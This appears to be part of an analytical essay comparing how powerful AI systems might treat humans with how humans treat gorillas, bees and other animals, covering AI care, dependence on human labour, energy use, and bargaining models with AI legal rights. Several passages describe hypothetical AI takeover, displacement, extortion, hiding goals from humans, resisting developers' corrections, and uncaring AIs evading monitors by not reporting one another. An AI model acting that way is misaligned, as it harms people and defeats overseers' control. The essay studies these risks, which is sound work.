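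Others expect AIs to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, a more limited attitude than affection. Most people would not build on a neighbour's garden even if they disliked the neighbour. An AI with a similar norm would have no reason to create humans if there were none, but it would have a reason to leave existing humans alone. This norm could be easier to learn than love because it is found throughout law, manners and ordinary morality. But many people in history have respected their neighbours' boundaries while ignoring those of anyone they considered inferior.

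Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks this hope is probably mistaken, for two reasons. The first is that a model's ability to predict what a caring person would write is weak evidence that the model cares. A novelist can write convincing dialogue for both a saint and a murderer, and training on human text requires a model to do the same. Soares accepts that models have some understanding of human values, but he thinks an AI could understand them perfectly well without being motivated by them.

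The results so far give this argument some support. Models' rankings changed with the kind of text they were writing, and their values in the travel test depended heavily on a few words about the company's brand, as we would expect if they were inferring what sort of character the situation called for. However, Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether their models' preferences had really changed or whether the models were predicting what a user would want. People also behave differently at work and at home, and we don't usually conclude that they care about nothing.

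Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. They could predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, and more accurately for larger models. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time. So the preferences are not just an accident of making the model answer "A" or "B". But the internal activity may represent what the model's current character would prefer, and stable preferences could still be unkind.

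Soares's second reason applies even if models do care about something. Training rewards behaviour that usually goes along with human welfare, so an AI may come to value things correlated with welfare instead of welfare itself. Suppose an AI learns to value messages from satisfied users. While its abilities are limited, the easiest way to get such messages is to help people. A much more powerful AI could write the messages itself, or create simple beings that send them constantly, and would then have no use for the people. Valuing the messages and valuing human welfare lead to the same behaviour until the AI is powerful enough to get the messages without helping people, so tests on weaker systems may not reveal the difference.

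Respect for boundaries may be less vulnerable to this problem, because it limits what an AI does without giving it a quantity to increase. An AI can satisfy the norm completely by staying out of a valley. But it still has to learn who has boundaries and what counts as crossing them, and it could get either wrong. For example, it might refuse to enter anyone's home but not count warming the river that the town drinks from as crossing a boundary.

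No test has settled the question, because nobody has observed an AI powerful enough to disregard humans without risk to itself. Some protection is plausible, since human influence over training gives people a better prospect than gorillas had, and the models reproduce a strong preference for human life in many settings. But the same models readily set a concern aside when a task does not mention it, which is a good reason not to count on that protection.

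### Building in a mother's care

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's neural networks, wants developers to deliberately make AI systems care about people. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a speech in Las Vegas in which he predicted that any capable AI agent would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He wants AI systems to have something like maternal instincts towards people, because the only model he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He does not think people should try to dominate AI systems instead.

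Hinton returned to the idea in October 2026 at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts this hope with another of his images, of AI as a tiger cub that may eat its owners once it grows up. The tiger is the more natural comparison for anyone who thinks care has to come from an animal's own nature. Hinton's proposal relies on the fact that developers, unlike a tiger's owner, have some say in the AI's nature.

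Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun would wire a system so that it could act only to achieve specific goals within fixed guardrails. These would include empathy and subservience to humans, along with simple rules such as not running people over. Such rules could prevent direct injuries, but an AI might still displace people without breaking them, for example by taking over a region's farmland.

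The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human parental care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, which TechCentral.ie endorses, a machine can at best simulate caring, and might stop doing so when its incentives change. The point about biology shows that an AI could not care in the way a mother does, but it doesn't rule out another mechanism that would make an AI protect people reliably, which is all that Hinton needs. The worry about incentives is more serious, and the travel test gives it some support.

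Harrison Dupré also questions the metaphor itself, asking in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* whether a maternal instinct exists at all. Mothers' experiences of birth and caregiving do vary a great deal. Even strong parental care responds to cues that something else can imitate, as a cuckoo chick does. A maternal AI might likewise find something that triggers its care more effectively than real people do, which is a biological version of Soares's second objection.

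Such care also might not last. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), Hinton himself has questioned whether a protective drive could endure in systems that can rewrite their own code. He had earlier said, in a remark Rogelberg quotes, that most caring AI systems would not want to lose the instinct "because they don't want us to die". An agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her child would refuse it, partly because she can foresee what would happen to the child.

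Mazeika and colleagues found a faint sign of this tendency in language models. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed, although the researchers saw no evidence that the models resisted such changes. If the tendency grows, it would help preserve an AI's real care for humans, but it would preserve a slightly mistaken version of that care just as firmly and give the AI a reason to resist developers who tried to correct it.

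## Do AI systems need the living world that humans and animals share?

People also protect nature out of self-interest, whether or not they care about animals. Forests store carbon and stop soil from washing away, wetlands filter water, and insects pollinate crops. Ecologists call these benefits ecosystem services. Many species survive because they live in places that people keep intact for other reasons. If AI systems depended on the same living world, even an indifferent AI would have a reason to keep the planet habitable.

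### How people depend on bees

Timberlake, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *Pollinators support the nutrition and income of vulnerable communities*, measured one of these services, pollination, in ten farming villages in Nepal. Over a year they recorded what 776 people ate and earned. Every two weeks during the flowering season they also recorded which insects visited the crops. They used these visits and the pollen the insects carried to estimate how much each species contributed to each harvest.

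Crops that depend on pollinators made up only 18 percent of the villagers' food by weight but supplied about two thirds of their vitamin A and folate. When Timberlake and colleagues simulated the complete loss of local pollinators, vitamin A intake fell by 21 percent and farming income by 44 percent on average, although the loss of income varied widely. The villagers have a strong reason to look after bees, yet records of native honeybees in the area suggest that pollinators are declining. Depending on a species does not guarantee that people will protect it.

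Self-interest also protects some species much better than others. Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues (2015), in *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument*, combined 90 studies from five continents of bees visiting crops. Wild bees added an average of $3,251 per hectare to the value of the crops, about as much as managed honeybees did. But 2 percent of the bee species in the regions studied made almost 80 percent of the visits, so a farmer who cared only about the harvest could let most bee species die out. In four countries that keep lists of threatened bees, an average of 44 percent of species were on the list, but those species accounted for only 0.3 percent of the bees on crops.

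Gorillas, like the rare bees, contribute little to harvests, so this kind of human self-interest helps them only indirectly, by keeping the planet habitable.

### What AI systems need instead

An AI needs electricity, computer chips, cooling, minerals for its equipment and constant repairs, but not breathable air, fertile soil or bees. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AIs running their own industry would probably have to adapt to the heat and pollution it caused. Machines might manage with better filters and stronger cooling, but people and gorillas could not adapt nearly as far. Humans limit pollution partly because they have to breathe it. AI systems would not have that reason to limit it, which makes human survival less likely than the conservation analogy suggests.

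For now, though, AI systems need people. Data centres "will not be wired, cooled, or commissioned" without electricians, pipefitters and welders, according to *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from CSIS, a think tank in Washington. The chips also wear out. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the processors that do most AI computing last five to seven years, although some people think they could last for decades with careful handling. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and much of the knowledge involved exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job.

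AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too. It could first learn to do all the work that keeps it running, but humans would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force people with the right skills to keep working, but it would then have to control a large number of people in many countries, at least until it had learned their jobs.

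In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, though nobody has mapped the whole chain. She thinks it more likely than not that a self-sufficient AI population will exist within ten years, meaning one that could maintain itself and go on multiplying if every human died. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never happening.

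Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that inadequate AI is the reason humanoid robots are not yet very useful, and she expects the AI to improve quickly. Lee also doubts that the robots' bodies are good enough. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is a poor substitute for a person who can work for 30 years. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies also can't copy robots the way they copy software. Lee expects businesses to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and to keep hiring people for the rest, because that will be cheaper than building a machine that can do everything.

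Lee also argues that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that chip factories already struggle to meet demand, so companies have a strong incentive to train AIs on this kind of work.

The slow progress of self-driving cars supports Lee's view that the last few percent of a job are the hardest to automate. But most people would gain little if AIs still needed humans only for that part. As Cotra points out, once AIs need only thousands of workers, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could do the work.

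### Needing workers without needing forests

AIs currently depend on the biosphere mostly through human workers, who have to eat, drink and breathe. As long as AIs need millions of these workers in mines, power stations and factories around the world, the AIs also need farmland, fresh water and a tolerable climate.

AIs could stop depending on the biosphere before they stop depending on human labour. If automation reduced the essential workforce to a few thousand people, AIs could feed those workers from greenhouses and filter their air. Everyone else could then lose their farmland without any risk to AI production. Alternatively, robots might replace every worker while AI industry still relied on rain to fill its reservoirs and on stable sea levels to keep its coastal power stations dry. People would then benefit from a habitable climate even though nobody needed their work.

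An AI that needed human labour would have reason to protect its electricians and chip engineers, much as farmers have reason to protect the most common bees. That protection would probably extend further, because skilled workers need farmers, doctors and teachers, and a new generation of engineers must eventually replace the current one. But it might not extend to a region that contributed nothing to AI production.

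Being useful does not guarantee a good life either. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on their book's website. People need chickens for eggs and meat, so they keep billions of them, often in miserable conditions, and have bred some to grow so large that they cannot walk. If synthetic beef became cheap, there would be many fewer cows.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how human labour could lose its value in stages. An AI population's independence is the share of its full output that it could keep up without humans. That share is zero today, because production would soon stop without them. Cotra names three later stages. At "adequacy", AIs could just barely keep production going alone. At "parity", removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", output would rise if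 humans stopped taking part, and their work would no longer be worth the cost of their food. Human labour could still protect people long after adequacy, because losing it would greatly reduce output. The next section discusses how much people could bargain for in that period.

### Would an indifferent AI burn the biosphere?

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even AIs that no longer needed the biosphere would have a reason to consume it. He starts from Yudkowsky's remark that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". Plants and animals contain energy, and burning them would let an AI do whatever it was already doing a little faster. The sun offers far more energy, but an AI could use both. If it were completely indifferent to life, it would harvest the biosphere whenever the fuel was worth the effort of collecting it.

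Soares adds that an AI could kill everyone without touching the biosphere. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze.

He estimates that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but warns that he is recalling an old calculation. Published figures allow a rough check:

- Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, according to Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*.
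- Dry plant matter weighs about twice as much as the carbon in it, the conversion used in *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*. This gives 900 billion tonnes.
- Burning wood releases roughly 18 to 20 megajoules per kilogram, according to measurements collected in *Wood chemical composition of forest management residues for bioenergy*. *Combining phytoremediation with bioenergy production* reports a similar range for other plants. At 19 megajoules per kilogram, all the world's plants contain about 1.7 × 10²² joules.
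- Spread over 149 million square kilometres of land, that is about 115 megajoules per square metre.
- Sunlight reaching the land averages 184 watts per square metre, according to *The energy balance over land and oceans*, or about 16 megajoules per square metre per day.

Dividing 115 by 16 gives about seven days of sunlight. Uncertainty in the mass of plants alone gives a range of six to nine days. Soares's figure is therefore slightly high as an average for land, but the right order of magnitude. A dense forest would yield much more than the average and a desert almost nothing. The sea contains so little living matter that burning all of it would yield only about an hour's worth of sunlight.

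The energy stored in plants is available only once, whereas sunlight keeps coming. For an AI that could collect all the sunlight falling on land, burning every plant would add about 2 percent to its energy supply in the first year, or 0.02 percent over a century. A smaller AI industry could run on the same fuel for much longer, but it would also need much less land for solar panels.

Soares's argument still holds despite this arithmetic, because a completely indifferent AI needs only some net gain, however small. But even a slight reason to leave the biosphere alone could easily outweigh that gain. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes this objection in a reply to Soares's post, calling the energy from the biosphere a rounding error and arguing that even a tiny preference about whether humans live would matter more. Soares answers that his post is only about AIs with no such preference,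 and that he thinks making an AI care a tiny bit would be almost as hard as aligning it fully. They therefore disagree mainly about how likely complete indifference is, which the energy calculation can't settle.

A small gain could matter more if several AIs were racing one another. Christiano notes that moving a few days faster does little for AI systems as a whole but could win one of them a much larger share of the resources.

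Christiano also thinks that the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere enclosing the sun. This seems right, at least for the earlier stages of AI expansion. Even an AI that never harvested a forest could ruin the climate by building a great deal of industry, if it had little reason to keep the air and temperature within the range people can survive.

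### Competing for the same land

Sharing a living world with humans has also been disastrous for many animals. People need the fertile, well-watered land where wildlife lives, and they have taken much of it. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since civilisation began. *Humans have depleted global terrestrial carbon stocks by a quarter* (Ganzenmüller, Obermeier and colleagues, 2025) estimates that vegetation and soils have lost 344 billion tonnes of carbon. The loss is a quarter rather than a half partly because this estimate includes soils as well as plants.

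The mass of wild land mammals has fallen to about a seventh of its level before humans helped wipe out many of the largest species. Humans and their livestock now outweigh wild mammals by more than 20 to 1. Hunting caused some of this loss, but farming took over the habitat of many of the remaining animals. Gorillas in the Virungas are confined to a small forest largely because the surrounding land is good for growing food.

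Machines do not need good soil. They could run on solar power in a desert, use seawater for cooling, or operate in space. Early competition for land between AIs and people might therefore be weaker than the competition between people and gorillas, which would make human survival more likely than the analogy suggests.

Kolasi's *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could use about 1,500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, as much as India uses now. Solar panels that turned a fifth of average sunlight into electricity could supply this from about 4,700 square kilometres, roughly 0.05 percent of the Sahara, not counting the gaps between rows.

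AI companies don't put all their data centres in remote places like the Sahara, because they also want power lines, fast network connections and skilled workers, which are easier to find near cities. AI's dependence on human labour therefore gives people some protection, but it also brings AI industry closer to where they live. Robots that could build and repair everything would make remote sites more practical, but they would also reduce the need for human workers. Mines would remain a problem, because they have to be where the ore is.

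The spare land would also run out if AI kept growing. Starting from the estimate for 2030, eleven doublings in electricity use would require enough solar panels to cover the Sahara, and four more would require enough to cover all the land on Earth. How quickly those doublings might happen is a separate question, but AI industry could expand through the first eleven with little effect on people's farmland and then take all of it within the next four.

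Other power sources would save land but not solve the problem. If AIs used nuclear fusion on Earth, or beamed power down from space, nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. After about 13 doublings, the heat would be roughly 2.7 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, similar to the net warming effect of human activity so far. The Spectator describes a more extreme, fictional scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI called Sable darkens the sky with solar cells until crops fail, and its fusion generators heat the planet until the oceans boil. Even if AIs kept all their machines in deserts, they could still make inhabited areas unlivable, because deserts share their air and climate with the rest of the world.

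## Can humans bargain where wild animals cannot?

A gorilla can't ask a farmer to leave a forest standing or offer him anything in return. People could negotiate with AI systems over farmland, rivers and waste heat, so they might not have to rely on the AIs' affection. How much negotiating would help people depends on what they could offer and on what would happen if the two sides failed to agree.

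### What ants could sell

People who doubt that powerful AIs would bargain with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts argues that most people misunderstand why, wrongly assuming that ants have nothing we want and that we would simply take it if they did. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops or carry glue into a crack in a wall. We couldn't take this work by force, because killing a colony yields only dirt and a few crumbs.

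Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. To gauge how much they could carry, she supposes a colony of meat ants strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial) in three weeks, about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could do the job for about $5 a day, while human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. The estimate is loose, partly because a colony that strips a carcass may not have a million ants, but even if it were off by a factor of several, ants would still cost less. Cleaning cafeteria floors is also among the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

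Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell ants what the job is or that they will be rewarded for it, and an ant may lack the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Even a very simple message would benefit both sides, such as an offer of a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the kitchen.

Many animals die because nobody can warn them to move. AIs can already talk to people, and could warn them that a valley was about to flood without explaining their most advanced ideas. This makes human survival more likely than the animal case suggests, especially where the danger is displacement.

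Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas AIs may come to do everything that people can. She thinks people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while, because AIs could become very powerful before they were better than people at every job.

### Useful animals don't get contracts

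Some readers of Grace's essay replied that humans already communicate with many useful animals and still don't trade with them as equals. Communication has helped people control dogs, for example, much more than it has helped dogs negotiate. A dog that stars in films may earn its trainer a fortune, but the dog gets only treats. If dogs don't do what people want, breeders can produce more obedient ones.

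Another reply was that trade with ants would also require the ants to keep their side of the bargain and people to have no cheaper way of getting the work done, such as a machine or a redesigned ant. Trade between AIs and humans might not meet either condition. Some people would treat an order to leave their land as an insult and sabotage whoever gave it, even if most of their neighbours accepted the deal. And an AI that could build a robot to do a person's job for less than the cost of feeding the person would have no commercial reason to hire anyone.

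Dogs are an imperfect comparison because, unlike humans, they can't strike or sue. But human history supports the critics too. Enslaved people could talk, and their work was very valuable, yet their owners took it without paying. They lacked enforceable legal rights, which suggests that a bargain between humans and AIs would also need a way to enforce it on both sides.

### Contracts and property for AIs

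The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving enforceable rights to the AIs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the fact that AI systems are now the property of the companies that make them. A company may delete or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own, so a misaligned AI that can plan ahead has a reason to resist. They represent this as a game in which each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The numbers are only illustrative, and the humans' payoff comes first:

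| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. Each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein argue that a law against switching AIs off would not solve it, because AIs would expect humans to repeal the law as soon as it became inconvenient.

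The right to make contracts lets the two sides trade. Humans might supply computing power, for example, in return for a cancer treatment. Suppose each exchange is worth 3 to each side. That is far less than the 5,000 either could gain by attacking, but the two sides can repeat an exchange, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than 5,000.

AIs would also need the right to own what they earned and to sue anyone who deliberately damaged them. Salib and Goldstein would not give them the right to privacy, to copy themselves freely or to improve their own abilities, because those rights could make AIs more dangerous. Once AIs owned property, they would have something to lose, so courts could deter them with fines.

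The figure of 1,667 exchanges assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that relaxing this assumption would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if both sides are patient. If each exchange is worth a fraction r less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/r, which is more than 5,000 only when r is below 0.06 percent. Each side can then discount the future by up to about 20 percent a year if exchanges are daily, but by almost nothing if they are yearly. The exact figures mean little, but the calculation shows that trade deters attack only if it is frequent and valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

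Salib and Goldstein also limit their proposal to AIs of "moderate power". These are roughly as capable as humans, within a wide margin, and would run a real risk if they fought us. A much stronger AI might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. They accept that in that case humans would die whether or not AIs had legal rights.

### When would an AI still hire people?

Humans might have something to sell even if AIs surpassed them at every task. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein illustrate with two workers. Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take her half an hour and cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Alice is twice as fast.

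An AI can copy itself, so it would not run short of time as Alice does, but it might run short of computer chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It can't look for primes with the chips it uses to control repair robots, so it might pay people to maintain its computers. People don't need AI chips to live, and the AI could pay them in something it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula.

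If the AI ran short of energy instead, the arrangement would collapse. People use energy too, and by assumption the AI could do the work with less of it. Its best option would be to take over the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might end this shortage by inventing practical fusion power, though waste heat would still be a problem.

Humans also own land, mines and power stations. An AI might prefer to buy these, since fighting over them would destroy some of what it wanted. But people can sell a mine only once, and afterwards they would have to live on the proceeds, which would be safe only while someone enforced their property rights.

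### Better off than before, or only better off than in a fight?

A bargain can benefit both sides and still leave one of them worse off than if they had never met. Suppose a gang charges a shopkeeper $100 a month not to burn down his shop. He would rather pay than lose the shop, and the gang would rather take the money than burn the shop down, but he would be better off if there were no gang.

The distinction between a no-interaction baseline and a disagreement point is central to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026). Each side's no-interaction baseline is how well off it would be if the other did not exist. Biologists call a relationship "mutualism" when it benefits both species, which means that each does better than this baseline. But a bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if the bargaining failed. For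 a shopkeeper threatened by a gang, the baseline is a shop with no gang and the disagreement point is a burnt shop.

In Mohseni's model, humans and AIs divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AIs get the rest. Human welfare is

u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, which lets people live as well as before on a smaller share.

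The AIs have a goal of their own, and their output towards it is

- κ(1 − x) if humans get at least x̄, the share that keeps human workers and institutions going;
- θκ(1 − x) if humans get less than that.

κ is the AIs' capability, meaning how much they produce per unit of resources. θ is their independence, which runs from 0, where they can produce nothing without people, to 1, where people add nothing to production.

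The AIs may also care about humans. Their overall payoff is

u_A(x) = (1 − α) × output + α × u_H(x),

where α measures how much they care. At 0 they are indifferent to people, and at 1 they want only what is good for people.

If bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction δ of their old welfare. This could happen without a war if the AIs outbid people for land and energy. The AIs lose γ, the harm that humans can inflict on them, which Mohseni measures as a fraction of what the AIs could produce at full productivity with all the resources.

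Suppose the AIs are indifferent (α = 0). A deal that keeps the human workforce going gives them κ(1 − x), and failing to agree gives them κ(θ − γ). They will accept the deal only if the first amount is larger, which means that

x < 1 − θ + γ.

Humans do better than before AI only if sx is greater than 1, so they need a share greater than 1/s. An agreement can therefore satisfy both sides only if

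1/s < 1 − θ + γ.

The left side is the share that humans need. The right side is their leverage, which is the AIs' dependence on them (1 − θ) plus the damage they can do to the AIs (γ). The AIs' capability cancels out, so a more capable AI is not automatically a worse partner, but it becomes one if it needs people less or if people can do it less damage.

### A worked example

Suppose AI makes the resources humans use ten times as productive. Humans then need only a tenth as much to be as well off as before. The table shows the largest share that indifferent AIs would accept in five situations, assuming x̄ is small.

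| Independence (θ) | Cost humans can impose (γ) | Largest share the AIs would accept | Can humans do as well as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes |

In the second row, comparative advantage is not enough to protect people, because their work adds only 5 percent and they need 10. Once the AIs are fully independent, humans can get a good deal only if they could destroy more than a tenth of the AIs' potential output.

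Humans' ability to bargain by threatening damage tends to shrink as the AIs grow. Suppose humans could destroy a fifth of AI output today. If that output doubled twice and the damage humans could do stayed the same, they could destroy only a twentieth, which would be too little to bargain with. Humans could keep up if new technology made their own resources productive equally fast, because they would then need a smaller share of resources. But each person would still need some land and food, however much the technology improved.

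Mohseni would not call a relationship that rests only on threats a mutualism, since the AIs would be better off if there were no humans. The AIs would also have a reason to remove the threat. Whether the ability to resist makes people safer is a separate question.

Even when a good deal exists, humans may not get it. Suppose the AIs depend on people completely but can hold out for the best terms. They will give people only enough to keep them working, or enough to match what they would have without an agreement, whichever is more. If 5 percent of resources keeps people working and they would lose half their old welfare if negotiations failed, their welfare ends up at 0.39, well below the 0.63 they had before AI. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's parameters. A deal that was good for both sides existed in 62 percent of them, but humans and indifferent AIs reached one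 in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

Competition also affects the terms. Rival AIs that wanted to work with the same people would offer them more, though never more than the value of what those people added. Rival groups of people would accept less and less, until each got no more than it would have without a deal. A group that alone controlled something essential, such as advanced chip factories, could avoid this. In one of Mohseni's examples, such a group makes up 5 percent of humanity and stays better off than before AI until the AIs are 92 percent independent, even if the AIs don't care about people at all. To stay better off, everyone else needs the AIs to care a great deal about people long before that point.

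### Bees and gorillas in the same model

Mohseni does not apply the model to conservation, but putting humans in the place of the AIs makes the two cases easier to compare.

On Timberlake and colleagues' figures, the Nepalese villagers would keep about 56 percent of their farming income without pollinators, so their independence from pollinators is about 0.56. If giving up some of their farming resources were the only way to keep their pollinators, they would gain by giving up almost any share below 44 percent. Bees need much less than that, so they have a great deal of leverage.

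Bees can't use the value of their work to bargain, because they can't name a price or go on strike. Farmers decide how much to leave for them and may not notice when it is too little. Rare bee species are in an even weaker position, because common bees can usually do the same work. This resembles Mohseni's result about groups that undercut one another.

Gorillas have almost no leverage over humans. The human economy would produce nearly as much without them, so our independence from them is close to 1, and they can do it almost no damage. Tourists pay to see gorillas because they like them, so the income reflects human care more than human dependence. If people were indifferent to gorillas, the model would allow no agreement as good for gorillas as a world without humans.

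Mountain gorillas have done much worse than they would have without any interaction with people, who have taken most of the land around the Virungas. Yet the gorillas survive, and their numbers are increasing. Mohseni's standard, the no-interaction baseline, is therefore much stricter than survival, and humans could fall far below it without dying out.

AIs depend on people today even more than farmers depend on bees, and people can strike, sue and explain what they need. While AIs remain this dependent, human survival is more likely than the history of wild animals suggests. If AIs became fully independent, people could still talk to them but would have much less to offer, which would put people closer to the gorillas' position.

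Some very unequal partnerships in nature do last. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Mohseni replies that the weaker partner survives in such cases because the stronger one still needs it or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Horses understood people well enough to work for them for thousands of years, but most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The remaining horses live largely on human terms, which is not what people hope for from a partnership with AI.

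### Could law or care replace leverage?

In the model, humans without leverage depend on how much the AIs care about them. In the example where people need a tenth of the resources, a fully independent AI with a capability of 10 must have an α of at least 0.61 for both sides to be better off together than apart. At a capability of 1,000, α must be at least 0.994. These figures depend on the units for human welfare and AI output, so they don't mean that an AI must be 99.4 percent benevolent in the everyday sense. But the required care does rise with capability in this model if the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that it always has a valuable use for more resources. An AI with a goal it could complete would need to care much less.

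One objection to Mohseni is that as the economy grows, keeping humans alive will take only a small share of its resources. Mohseni agrees that this may happen, but points out that an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to spend even a small share on them. Growth does reduce how much an AI would have to care about people to keep them alive.

Another objection is that law could protect humans after they lose their leverage, as it protects people who are too frail to defend themselves. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, has suggested that people could live on retirement income from what they own. But someone has to enforce that ownership. Park rangers can protect gorillas because they belong to the same species as the poachers and have the state's backing. If only AIs were strong enough to restrain other AIs, people would depend on the enforcing AIs to care about them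 or to have built-in limits. Law would then shift the problem of making AIs care about people onto the enforcers without solving it.

Enforcement matters even if most AIs care about people. Suppose caring AIs leave a tenth of their resources to people, while uncaring ones keep everything and so grow faster. If monitors catch an uncaring AI 30 percent of the time and take half its resources, it loses 15 percent on average. That is more than the caring AIs give away, so the uncaring AIs die out. If monitors catch it less than 20 percent of the time, the uncaring AIs spread. When the monitors come from the same population and uncaring AIs don't report one another, uncaring AIs are caught less often as they become more common. In the 30 percent example, they would take over once they made up more than a third of the AIs.

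### Would independent AIs have any reason to harm people?

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes legal rights for AIs along Salib and Goldstein's lines. In the discussion that follows, Barnett argues that losing leverage would make humans safer as well as weaker. As people lost control of governments and the economy, AIs would find it easier to harm them but would gain less by doing so. Barnett compares this with our relationship to hunter-gatherers. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them might have a reason to fight them. They don't, so most of us never think of them as an obstacle.

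This is a good argument against expecting AIs to wage war on a powerless humanity. It is a weaker argument against displacement, which requires no hostility. Farmers and states took most of the land that hunter-gatherers lived on because they wanted the land, whether or not the people on it posed a threat. In Mohseni's terms, Barnett is right if humans lose nothing when bargaining fails (δ = 0). That could be true while AI industry fits into deserts, but not once AIs can outbid people for farmland.

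Barnett anticipates the comparison with wild animals, which people often kill because protecting them is costly. He thinks humans would fare better partly because they can negotiate, plan and organise, even if they contribute little to the economy. These abilities would make humans easier to accommodate. An AI that wanted a valley could arrange for the people living there to move, whereas conservationists have to guard gorillas all day. The AI would still need some reason to accommodate humans, but a weaker reason would be enough.

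Barnett also suggests that AIs might adopt a norm against harming less capable beings because today's AIs could fall behind later ones, just as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old. But the norm would protect humans only if AIs defined it broadly enough to include them. People who support pensions because they expect to need one have no similar reason to protect gorillas. He also suggests that people could keep up with AIs by enhancing themselves or uploading their minds. That might preserve some people's bargaining power, but it would do little for those who did neither.

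The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that a bargain with a stronger party can amount to extortion. An AI might offer not to release a pandemic if people doubled its wealth. Paying would be better for both sides than the pandemic, but the same AI or another could then demand much more. Byrnes argues that the terms would worsen as people became weaker, until the AIs offered them only a painless death in return for not resisting.

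Barnett accepts that extortion could happen, but doubts that it would leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed. He thinks AIs would create so much wealth that humans could still have a comfortable retirement, though he admits he has not fully defended this view. Mohseni's model shows why it needs a defence. In its example, people ended up with less than two thirds of their former welfare when the AIs held out for the best terms, even though resources were ten times as productive in human hands as before and the AIs could produce nothing without people.

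## Does the ability to resist protect humans or endanger them?

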